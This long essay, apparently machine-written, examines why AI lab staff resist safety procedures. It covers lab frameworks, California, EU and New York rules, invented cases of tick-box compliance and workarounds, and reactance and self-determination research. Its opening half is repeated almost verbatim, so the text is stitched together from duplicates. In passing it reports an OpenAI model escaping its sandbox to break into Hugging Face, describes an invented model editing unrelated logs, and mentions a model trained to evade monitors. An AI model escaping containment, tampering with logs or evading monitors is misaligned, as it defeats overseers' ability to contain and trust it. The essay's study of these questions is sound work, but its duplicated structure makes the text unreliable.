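# Safety rules inside AI labs: why researchers resist them and what makes compliance last

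## Safety rules in AI labs, and the difference between obeying and accepting them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence require their researchers and engineers to follow safety procedures, such as reviews, isolation rules and monitoring requirements, to prevent harm during research and release. The stakes are highest at the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their procedures cover internal work as well as finished products, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In July 2026, a research model at OpenAI escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

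Safety procedures slow work down, and they protect no one if staff get around them. Researchers at a frontier lab are unusually able to do this, because they know the computing systems and often understand the risk better than the person who wrote the rule. A lab therefore has reason to care about more than compliance, which means doing what a procedure requires, whatever the motive. It also has to consider whether researchers internalize a rule, which means they accept the reason for it as their own and so follow it even when no one is watching.

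### What a researcher meets in 2026

OpenAI sets out its rules for research work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its rules for tests, releases and incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on much the same things. Put together, the rules come in six kinds:

- Researchers run model-written code in isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, which limit the files, tools and networks that a model can reach.
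- Automated monitors watch what models do in training, testing and staff use, and alert human teams to a suspected breach.
- Capability tests measure whether a model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, in which case it needs stronger safeguards.
- A model has to pass a safety review before staff use it in their everyday work, and another before release to the public.
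- Encryption, logging and sign-off by more than one person limit access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it.
- Staff report suspected incidents, and a response team investigates and decides whether the company must tell a government.

Some safety rules run in the background, and researchers hardly notice them until something stops working. Reviews, however, require one person to prepare evidence and another to judge it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The paperwork is likely to grow. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing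 any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

### Which rules are law

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the legal duties for lab staff. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company in that group must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and secures its weights. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and give staff who work on risk a way to raise concerns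 anonymously.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, covering models on the European market from 10^25 operations. Most of the large labs, though not Meta, have signed the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply. Signatories commit to evaluations by people with enough access and time, to outside evaluators for most new models, and to security against both outsiders and insiders (a model that tries to copy itself out of the company counts as an insider). They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, with the two-day deadline applying to serious disruptions of critical infrastructure. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles the Californian law but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

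Neither the Californian nor the European regime regulates a lab's daily procedures in much detail. Companies largely decide for themselves how a sandbox works, which tests a model takes before staff may use it and who signs the form. Under SB 53, however, a company must keep the promises in its published framework, and breaking one can cost it up to $1 million per violation. A review that began as an internal habit therefore becomes a legal commitment once the company writes it into that framework. OpenAI accordingly keeps two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal baseline, and the *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, including practices OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond current legal requirements.

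Whether a safety rule comes from the company or from the law matters less to the individual researcher than to the company. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main document on catastrophic risk, as a "voluntary framework", but it is voluntary only for the company. An employee who breaks it is in noncompliance, and Anthropic has a separate policy on how colleagues can report that without retaliation. For employees, then, a company rule like this is a mandate, a procedure that management or the law imposes and that staff are not free to decline. Fines under SB 53 also fall on the company rather than on the researcher who skips a step.

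### Four responses to one review

When OpenAI lets employees move a model out of the research sandbox and into ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, 日本時事新聞 reports. Before that, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as slipping past security restrictions, and replays recorded sessions from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access, built new tests and added monitoring before it restored access for some of the staff.

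Now suppose that a team at some lab has a new model, wants it for tomorrow's coding work, and has this review in the way. (The people in what follows are invented.)

One researcher runs the required tests, then reads a sample of the sessions herself because she believes that a badly behaved model with access to the source code could do real harm. She notices that the model has twice edited a log file unrelated to its task. The form has no field for this, but she reports it anyway, which delays her own team by another week. This is internalized compliance, and a rule could not easily have made her do the extra reading.

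A colleague runs the same tests, pastes in the risk assessment from the previous model and files the form without opening a single session. This is tick-box compliance, because he has recorded the step as done without doing what makes it useful. His paperwork looks as good as hers, and may look better because it contains no anomaly to investigate.

A workaround is a way to get work done that avoids or alters a required step. The team might register the new model as a minor update to one that has already passed review, or officially leave it in the research environment while quietly sending everyday work there. Nobody has refused the review, but the reviewers don't know that one was needed.

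Open refusal is the least comfortable of the four for everyone. A researcher tells the reviewers that he will not submit the model because the tests consist of short tasks, while the model works for days at a time, so a pass would give false comfort. He may be wrong, or he may simply be in a hurry, but management now knows about his objection and can answer it, which it could not do if he had quietly worked around the rule. The EU Code seems to reflect the value of this, since it requires signatories to let staff challenge risk decisions openly.

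The four cases do not cover every possibility. Someone might do the review thoroughly only because an auditor will check it. That protects people as well as the first researcher's work does, as long as the auditor keeps coming. The cases also do not sort people into types, since the same person may treat the weight-access rules as sacred and the review form as a nuisance.

### Opposing a procedure is not opposing safety

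I don't think the four responses can be ranked by commitment to safety, though it is an easy mistake to put the careful reviewer at the top and the refuser at the bottom.

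## Safety rules in AI labs, and the difference between obeying and accepting them

Companies that develop AI require their researchers and engineers to follow safety procedures, which are steps in research or release work meant to prevent harm, such as reviews, isolation rules and monitoring requirements. The stakes are highest at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their procedures cover internal work as well as finished products, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In July 2026, a research model at OpenAI escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

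These procedures slow work down, and they protect no one if staff get around them. Researchers at a frontier lab are well equipped to do that because they know the computing systems and may know more about the risk than the person who wrote the rule. A lab therefore has reason to care about internalization as well as compliance. Compliance means doing what a procedure requires, whatever the motive. Internalization means accepting the reason for a rule as one's own, and so following it even when no one is watching.

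### What a researcher meets in 2026

OpenAI sets out its rules for research work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its rules for tests, releases and incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on many of the same things. Put together, the rules come in six kinds:

- Researchers run model-written code in isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, which limit the files, tools and networks that a model can reach.
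- Automated monitors watch what models do in training, testing and staff use, and alert human teams to a suspected breach.
- Capability tests measure whether a model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, in which case it needs stronger safeguards.
- A model has to pass a safety review before staff use it in their everyday work, and another before release to the public.
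- Encryption, logging and sign-off by more than one person limit access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it.
- Staff report suspected incidents, and a response team investigates and works out whether the company must tell a government.

Some safety rules work in the background, and researchers hardly notice them until something stops working. Reviews are more intrusive, because one person has to prepare evidence and another has to judge it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The paperwork is likely to grow. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before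 continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

### Which rules are law

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the legal duties for lab staff. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their models' weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, and give staff who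 work on risk a way to raise concerns anonymously.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for models on the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. Meta has not signed it and must show compliance by other means. Signatories commit to giving evaluators enough access and time, using outside evaluators for most new models, and maintaining security against both outsiders and insiders, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Their deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles the Californian law but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.

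Neither the Californian nor the European regime regulates a lab's daily procedures in much detail. Company policy largely determines how a sandbox works, which tests a model takes before staff may use it and who signs the form. But SB 53 makes the promises in a company's published framework binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so an internal review becomes a legal commitment once the company writes it into that framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the legal baseline and a separate *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond current legal requirements.

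Whether a safety rule comes from the company or the law matters less to individual researchers than it may seem. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on catastrophic risk, as a "voluntary framework", which means it is voluntary for the company. Anthropic also has a policy on how to report noncompliance with it without retaliation, which would make little sense if staff could choose whether to follow the rules. For employees, a company rule of this sort is a mandate, meaning a procedure that management or the law imposes and that staff are not free to decline. The SB 53 fines fall on the company, so a researcher who skips a step does not pay them.

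### Four responses to one review

Once OpenAI moves a model out of the research sandbox and into its employees' ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, 日本時事新聞 reports. Before that, OpenAI reviews the model by testing for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and by replaying recorded sessions from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

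Now suppose that a team at some lab has a new model, wants it for tomorrow's coding work, and has this review in the way. (The people in what follows are invented.)

One researcher runs the required tests and then reads a sample of the sessions herself, because she believes that a badly behaved model with access to the source code could do real harm. She notices that the model has twice edited a log file unrelated to its task. The form has no field for this, but she reports it anyway, even though her own team has to wait another week as a result. This is internalized compliance, and it would be hard to write a rule that got someone to do the extra reading if they did not see the point of it.

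A colleague runs the same tests, but he pastes in the risk assessment from the previous model and files the form without opening a single session. This is tick-box compliance, which means recording a step as done without doing what makes it useful. His paperwork looks as good as hers, and may look better because it contains no anomaly to investigate.

A workaround gets the work done while avoiding or altering a required step. The team might register the new model as a minor update of one that has already passed review, or keep it officially in the research environment while quietly sending everyday work there. Nobody has refused the review, and the reviewers don't know that one was needed.

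Open refusal is probably the least comfortable response for everyone involved. A researcher might tell the reviewers that he will not submit the model because the tests consist of short tasks, while the model works for days at a time, so a pass would be falsely reassuring. He may be wrong or just in a hurry, but management now knows about the objection and can answer it, which it cannot do with a workaround it has never heard of. The EU Code partly allows for this, since signatories must let staff challenge risk decisions openly.

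Real cases will be messier. Someone might do the review thoroughly, including the sessions, only because an auditor will check it. That protects people as well as the first researcher's work does, as long as the audits continue. The same person may also believe the rules on weight access must never be broken, yet see the review form as a nuisance.

### Opposing a procedure and opposing its goal

A researcher can object to a safety rule for two different reasons. She may oppose the goal, because she thinks talk of catastrophic risk is overblown and the lab should not give up speed for it. Or she may share the goal but think this particular procedure serves it badly. Ranking these responses by commitment to safety, with the careful reviewer at the top and the refuser at the bottom, would confuse the two objections.

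The refuser with the long-running model is in the second position, and his complaint has some basis. OpenAI concluded from its experience with long tasks that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The labs also revise their own rules often. Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4. An employee who criticised the old text in January would have been criticising rules that the company was about to replace.

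A researcher can want stricter safety than her employer does and still bypass a safety review. For example, someone who builds monitors for catching misbehaving models may need access to a new model to test whether her monitors still work. If the review queue is two weeks long, she might borrow a colleague's access, reasoning that an untested monitor is the greater danger. Safety rules do delay safety research in practice. When OpenAI tightened its research environments after the Hugging Face incident, safety and alignment work also had to move to the new systems, though OpenAI gave it priority. Her workaround is still unwise, because the reviewers may know of a hazard that she does not, and the access rules would protect very little if everyone with a good cause borrowed access. But a lecture on catastrophic risk would not change her behavior, since she already believes in the risk, whereas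 a faster review queue might.

The reverse is just as possible, and harder to spot. Someone who thinks the whole safety process is for show may still file every form on time.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

If attitudes and behaviour can differ like this, we learn little by asking people whether they comply. Someone who skipped a step has a reason to deny it. A reviewer who only ticked the boxes can truthfully say he completed the review. And people who use a workaround for long enough may stop thinking of it as one, and so honestly fail to mention it.

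A company's account of its own safeguards can be sincere and still be wrong, as Anthropic's was for months. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. To its credit, Anthropic made the correction itself. The lapse was technical and, as far as anyone has reported, did not involve staff resisting a rule, so it illustrates only one way that self-reports go wrong.

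Labs rely on what their staff tell them. Anthropic's standard tests of whether its models could work autonomously had mostly stopped being informative by early 2026, and its finding on the risk from automated research rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees, as the research organisation METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Those employees were judging a model, and they would have had more reason to distort their answers if they had been asked about reviews they had skipped themselves.

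Some procedures leave better evidence of compliance than others. A network boundary either blocks a connection or does not, and a log of who opened the weights does not depend on anyone's memory. A review is harder to verify because its valuable part, thinking about the model, leaves little trace. Outside scrutiny may help. OpenAI has begun to bring in independent assessors, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, but it is unclear whether researchers keep the rules when the assessors are absent. A study that observed what people did with a rule therefore deserves more weight than one that asked them what they did or intended to do.

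### Five explanations of resistance

There are five main explanations for why a capable researcher who accepts that models can be dangerous would file an empty review or avoid one. More than one can be true of the same person.

- The rule takes away a freedom that she was used to having, and the loss itself makes her want it back, a motive that psychologists call reactance.
- She has never come to hold the reason for the rule as her own, so she follows it only while someone is watching.
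- The review costs too much time and effort, and people will spend only so much of either on rules that do not serve their main task.
- She has looked at the procedure as an expert and concluded that it does not work, or that whoever wrote it does not understand the research.
- Her managers set deadlines and hand out promotions in ways that reward speed, and she has drawn the obvious conclusion about how much the safety policy matters to them.

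## Resistance as a defence of freedom: reactance theory

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, which holds that people may want a lost freedom back even if they had little use for it before. If the theory applies to AI labs, a researcher may resent a five-minute safety review that she would have recommended herself, just because she no longer has a choice. An explanation based on the time and effort the review takes would not predict her resentment.

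### Brehm's theory in four steps

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) breaks the theory into four steps. First, a person believes she has a particular freedom, meaning she knows the option exists and feels able to take it. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) points out that losing a freedom cannot arouse reactance in people who never thought they had it. A researcher who never expected to copy model weights onto her own laptop should therefore not mind a rule against it.

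Second, something threatens or removes the freedom. A ban removes it, while advice, social pressure or an extra form only makes it harder to use. Even a favour can be a threat if the recipient feels she has to return it. Third, the threat arouses reactance, an unpleasant state that pushes the person to act.

Fourth, she tries to restore the freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. When open defiance is too risky, people may come to like the forbidden option more, watch others take it, disparage whoever made the rule, or exercise a related freedom.

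In a lab, these indirect responses would be hard to trace. A researcher who has to submit her experiments for review might do so every time, and the review records would show perfect compliance. But she might also tell new colleagues that the safety team doesn't understand machine learning, or get careless about an unrelated task such as logging.

People who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom may give up and stop feeling reactance. Reactance seems to be stronger when regaining the freedom looks moderately difficult than when it looks impossible. If so, a form that a clever engineer could avoid filling in may provoke more resistance than a network boundary that nobody can cross.

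### Why researchers might feel it strongly

According to the theory, reactance is stronger when the freedom is important, when the threat to it is severe, and when the person had expected to keep it. The evidence for the details is uneven. Several experiments have found that more severe threats arouse more reactance. Brehm also thought that reactance depends on the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but one early study supported this, another did not, and there has been little work on it since.

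Researchers who are used to choosing their own experiments would probably score high on all three. Deciding what to try next is a large part of the job, and careers depend on it. A review or an isolation rule can delay a whole line of work. Many researchers could also once start an experiment without asking anyone, either at a university or at the same lab when its rules were looser. This is only a deduction from the theory, though, and nobody seems to have measured reactance among AI researchers.

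If the deduction is right, staff who join after a lab introduces a review should resent it less than those who remember working without it. Frequent rule changes could also be a problem. Two of the psychologists who wrote *Don't Tread on Me* have proposed a "reactive spiral", in which one threat to people's freedom leaves them angry and more sensitive to the next if it comes before the anger fades. Anthropic's repeated revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy might have this effect, although a revision that loosens a rule would presumably not count as a threat.

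Rosenberg and colleagues report an experiment in which participants who felt safe and certain reacted worse to a controlling message than to a supportive one, while the wording made no difference for participants who felt uncertain. Applying this to an AI company is a stretch, but researchers may show less reactance when they are worried than when they are confident, so the weeks after a serious incident might be a relatively easy time to introduce a rule.

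### How psychologists measure reactance

Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. This made the theory too easy to confirm, because they could blame reactance whenever a health campaign failed.

In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen used messages about flossing and student drinking to test four definitions of reactance: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, and a blend of the two whose effects cannot be separated. The blend fitted the data best on both topics. Reynolds-Tylus describes a later meta-analysis of 20 studies and 4,942 people that also supported it.

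Under Dillard and Shen's method, participants read a message and rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them. They also write down what they were thinking as they read. Coders split this text into separate thoughts, discard emotions and anything irrelevant, and count the thoughts that oppose the message. Researchers usually add a scale for the feeling of threat, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", because anger can have other causes, such as bad grammar. Threat seems to come before reactance, as the theory predicts. In a web experiment with 955 people, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, found that this sequence fitted the data better than the alternatives.

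Counter-arguing is awkward to measure in experts because the method cannot distinguish someone who argues to defend his freedom from someone who argues because the rule is bad. The invented researcher described earlier would not submit a long-running model for review because the tests consisted of short tasks. Coders would count his objection as a negative thought. If he was also annoyed and felt that the lab was making his decisions for him, he would score as reactant, even though his objection might be correct.

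### How large the effect is

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. In line with the theory, forceful wording was generally associated with a feeling of threat, that feeling with reactance, and reactance with less persuasion. The results varied widely between studies, partly with the participants' age and gender. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, describes the link between reactance and less persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. She also notes that the team excluded studies of behaviour that benefits others, such as organ donation. This limits the review's relevance here, because AI safety procedures mostly protect other people.

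*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a synthesis of 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, is the best source for the size of each link. Forceful wording correlated with reactance at r = .20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was .21 for anger alone and .17 for negative thoughts alone.

A correlation of .20 means that the wording of the message accounts for 4% of the variance in reactance (the square of .20 is .04). The other 96% comes from differences between people, topics and situations, and from measurement error. The effect is modest, but larger than 4% suggests. If the two groups were the same size and reactance were normally distributed, about 58% of the people who read the forceful version would be above the overall median for reactance, compared with 42% of those who read the mild one.

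A lab presumably cares less about irritation than about whether people go along with the rule. *Message effects on psychological reactance* also gives correlations with persuasion, which are −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts. Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by each route:

- Through anger: .21 × −.23 = −.048, or about 0.2% of the variance in persuasion.
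- Through negative thoughts: .17 × −.18 = −.031, or about 0.1%.

It would be wrong simply to add the two, because the angry readers are often the same people as the ones arguing back.

The multiplication relies on strong assumptions. It treats the link from reactance to persuasion as causal, but people who disliked the advice from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade, in which case the true effect is even smaller. It also assumes that both links hold in the same people, although the studies behind them are not all the same. Measurement error has the opposite effect, since it usually makes correlations look weaker than they are. The result also leaves out any effect that forceful wording has other than through reactance, such as making an instruction clearer.

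I think a more important problem is that these experiments compare two tones of voice. Readers are free to ignore the leaflet whether it uses "must" or "consider". A lab that cuts off a network connection takes an option away, so reactance to a mandate could be much larger than these experiments found. Research on vaccination mandates comes closer to that case.

### From irritation to behaviour

Most reactance studies show people a single message and then ask what they intend to do. Krpan and Dolan (2021), in *You Must Stay at Home!*, followed up to ask what people had done. In autumn 2020 they asked 1,969 people in the UK to pick one COVID-19 recommendation that they could follow better, such as washing their hands more often. One group received no other instruction. Another received a polite request that they were free to decline, and a third was ordered to follow the recommendation in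 all circumstances that day and for the next two. The researchers contacted everyone again on the third day.

| Average score | No instruction | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to autonomy (1–7) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Anger at the message (1–7) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Intention to comply (0–10) | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Reported compliance (0–4) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The command clearly annoyed people and produced weaker intentions than the polite request. But it still produced stronger intentions than no instruction, a comparison most earlier experiments omitted. The small gap in reported compliance between the polite and commanding versions was no longer statistically significant once Krpan and Dolan corrected for the number of tests, and it almost disappeared when they pooled the result with an earlier study of their own. The pooled estimate is imprecise, with a margin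 of more than a third of a point either way, so a moderate effect on behaviour remains possible. The compliance scores are also self-reported.

In a companion study of 1,719 people, commands felt less threatening to participants who thought their own choices could affect society. By analogy, researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously might mind an order less than their sceptical colleagues. The evidence is thin, because none of the similar patterns in the larger study remained significant after the statistical correction.

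Other results on behaviour are mixed. *Persuasive Messages Social Norms and Reactance* (2022) describes a survey of 681 people during a university's campaign for mask-wearing. The campaign aroused reactance, and respondents who were more reactant wore masks less, as did those who often saw others without masks. Because the survey took a fresh sample each time instead of following individuals, the results cannot show whether reactance made people wear masks less or whether people who already disliked masks resented the campaign.

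Reactance does not always lead to defiance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, found no meta-analytic evidence that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change backfire, though they may irritate part of the audience. Messages do sometimes backfire, however. In an experiment cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, students drank more after strongly worded messages about alcohol than after mild ones.

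### Security policies at work

The evidence closest to an AI lab comes from research on employees and information security policies. Lowry and Moody (2015), in *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model*, argue that organisational control, meaning the ways a company directs its staff, makes employees more likely to comply with a new security policy, while reactance makes them less likely to. They showed 320 professionals from a range of industries a new policy, written as an ordinary company memo, and examined how they would be likely to respond. The results largely supported the model. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining opposing compliance motivations towards organizational information security policies* (2013), also linked reactance to anger at the organisation.

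If the model is right, one memo can have opposing effects on compliance at once. A lab that sees compliance rise after announcing a rule might conclude that nobody minded, when it has also lost some goodwill it will need for the next rule. But how people respond to a memo is weak evidence of how they will treat a policy after living with it for six months.

Some employees may retaliate against a policy rather than just ignore it. For *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*, Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015) surveyed 553 professionals about computer misuse and other retaliation after a company tightens its security rules. Employees who felt that the rules restricted their freedom were more inclined to retaliate, partly because they trusted the company less. The severity, certainty and speed of punishment had no significant influence. This result is worrying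 for a frontier lab because an angry employee with access to model weights could do far more harm than one who skips a form.

Few of these studies involve experts on the rule in question. Wall and Palvia (2013), in *Control-Related Motivations and Information Security Policy Compliance*, found that reactance-prone employees had weaker intentions to comply, but they had only 31 usable responses from local government staff, two of whom worked in IT. Moody, Siponen and Pahnila (2018), in *Toward a Unified Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, tried to measure reactance as an attempt to reassert control, but the questions that survived their statistical analysis instead measured denial that there was a security problem. They suggest that this denial may come from a lack of technical knowledge. AI researchers who object to a sandbox seldom lack such knowledge.

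Not every independent-minded researcher is reactant. Pavey and Sparks (2009), in *Reactance, autonomy and paths to persuasion*, gave 122 people information about the risks of alcohol. Participants with a stronger sense of autonomy, which Pavey and Sparks associate with weighing things up openly, were more inclined to drink responsibly. More reactant participants had less motivation of their own to do so, at least when they knew who the information came from. An AI researcher who insists on thinking a rule through for herself may therefore be a good candidate for internalizing it.

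## Accepting a rule as one's own: self-determination theory

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in a 1985 book, tries to explain why some people keep following a rule after the checks stop and others don't. It holds that persistence depends more on the kind of motivation people have than on the amount. On this view, someone may resist a safety review because she has never found her own reason for doing it, rather than because she is defending a freedom, as reactance theory supposes.

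### Three psychological needs

Deci and Ryan think people naturally tend to adopt the rules and values of those around them, even when the work involved is dull. How fully they do so depends on whether their surroundings satisfy three needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) defines something as a need only if people function better with it and worse without it. Wealth and fame don't qualify, because people who pursue them hard tend to have lower well-being.

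A safety review could frustrate any of these needs. A researcher may have no say in how she gathers the evidence. She may have to estimate risks on a form without knowing how, and never find out whether her answers were any good. Or she may know the reviewers only as strangers who turn things down. Giving her more choice would do little to help if she doesn't know how to estimate the risks.

The evidence is strongest for autonomy. Deci, Ryan and Williams acknowledged that their work on competence had mostly examined whether people enjoy a task, not whether they internalize a rule. The needs are also hard to separate at work. Deci, Olafsen and Ryan (2017) point out in *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations* that managers who support autonomy usually support competence and relatedness too.

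### Four reasons for writing the same record

Suppose a lab requires staff to document risky experiments, and a researcher there has trained a model to evade its monitors to see whether they would catch it. She now has to record what the model could access, what went wrong and how she ended the run. Self-determination theory places her possible motives for doing so on a scale from least to most autonomous.

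| Motive | What keeps her writing | How she might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | Orders, rewards and penalties | "They'll cut my computing time if I don't." |
| Introjected regulation | Guilt, shame and pride | "I'd feel like a fraud if someone found a blank page." |
| Identified regulation | She accepts the purpose | "The next team needs to know how the model got past the monitor." |
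| Integrated regulation | The purpose fits with her other values | "It's part of running an experiment properly, even when I'm in a hurry to publish." |

Someone with no reason to write the record is below the bottom of the scale, in a state psychologists call amotivation. Intrinsic motivation, at the other end, means doing something because it is interesting or fun. Few people feel that way about incident records, so a lab can realistically hope for identified or integrated regulation. Psychologists usually call external and introjected motives "controlled" and identified, integrated and intrinsic motives "autonomous".

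Introjection is easy to mistake for real acceptance because the person follows the rule without supervision. In a study of schoolchildren that Deci, Ryan and Williams describe, children driven by guilt and children who valued the work both reported trying hard, and both groups' parents rated them as motivated. But the guilt-driven children were more anxious and coped badly with failure, while the others coped constructively. This is a guess, but if adults are similar, a researcher who documents her work to protect her image as a careful person might do it very well until she has to record her own mistake, which is the record a lab would most want to have.

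Psychologists disagree about whether these motives form a single scale. In hundreds of studies, neighbouring motives on the scale have correlated more strongly than distant ones, as one would expect if the scale were real. However, Chemolli and Gagné found in 2014 that workplace data did not fit a statistical model with only one dimension. Deci, Olafsen and Ryan reply that they would not have expected it to, because each motive has its own character as well as a place in the order. The dispute matters in practice because some researchers combine a person's answers into one index of autonomous versus controlled motivation. Such an index could give the same middling score to an employee who feels both conviction and fear strongly and to one who feels hardly any of either.

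### How a person can be autonomous while obeying

In self-determination theory, autonomy means endorsing what one does. Unlike freedom in reactance theory, it does not depend on how many options a person has. A researcher whose lab has cut her experiments off from the internet has fewer options, but she can work within that restriction with full autonomy if she agrees with the reason for it. A colleague might stay until midnight checking logs because he would despise himself otherwise. Nobody ordered him to stay, so he has lost no freedom in reactance theory's sense, but self-determination theory still classes his motive as controlled.

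Reactance theory and self-determination theory often make the same prediction, because orders and threats tend to make people feel less autonomous. They differ most over a mandate whose purpose staff accept. Reactance theory suggests some resentment even then, whereas Deci and Ryan would expect willing compliance if the lab introduces the mandate well. Self-determination theory is therefore more hopeful for a lab, which can hardly make the protection of model weights optional but can still support autonomy by giving reasons, acknowledging the burden and leaving real choices. For example, a researcher might have to document every risky run but decide for herself how to lay out the record.

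### The 1994 experiment

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested whether people would internalize a task that nobody was likely to enjoy. Participants searched a computer screen for random dots of light and pressed a key whenever they saw one. The experimenters varied three things about how they presented the task:

- They gave a meaningful reason for doing it, or did not.
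- They acknowledged that it might be boring, or did not.
- They emphasised choice and kept pressuring language to a minimum, or were more controlling.

The experimenters measured internalization by how much participants chose to continue the task afterwards. The participants were then in roughly the same situation as a researcher whose lab has stopped checking her records. The reason, the acknowledgement and the sense of choice all increased internalization.

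Some people also persisted in the more controlling conditions, which would look like success to anyone counting only key presses. But the experimenters had also asked participants how much choice they felt, how important the task seemed and how much they enjoyed it. People who persisted more tended to give higher ratings on all three in the supportive conditions, but lower ratings in the controlling ones. Deci and colleagues concluded that those who persisted in the controlling conditions had introjected the demand, meaning that they had taken it in without accepting it as their own.

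If staring at dots for longer simply made people like it less, the correlations should have been negative in the supportive conditions too, but there they were positive. However, the experimenters inferred introjection from the pattern of correlations, without observing any guilt. The task was also trivial, and participants gave up little by persisting with it. A researcher deciding whether to write up last night's experiment, by contrast, has a deadline, colleagues waiting for results and enough expertise to notice if the official reason for doing so is a poor one.

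Pressure may also affect how well people do a task. In a 1984 experiment by Benware and Deci, college students read an article on neuropsychology. One group expected a graded exam and the other expected to teach the material. The groups memorised the facts equally well, but the students who expected an exam had a weaker grasp of the concepts connecting them. Tick-box compliance is similar in that people complete the steps an auditor can easily count but think less carefully. The comparison is imperfect, because preparing to teach may improve understanding for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

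### Supportive managers

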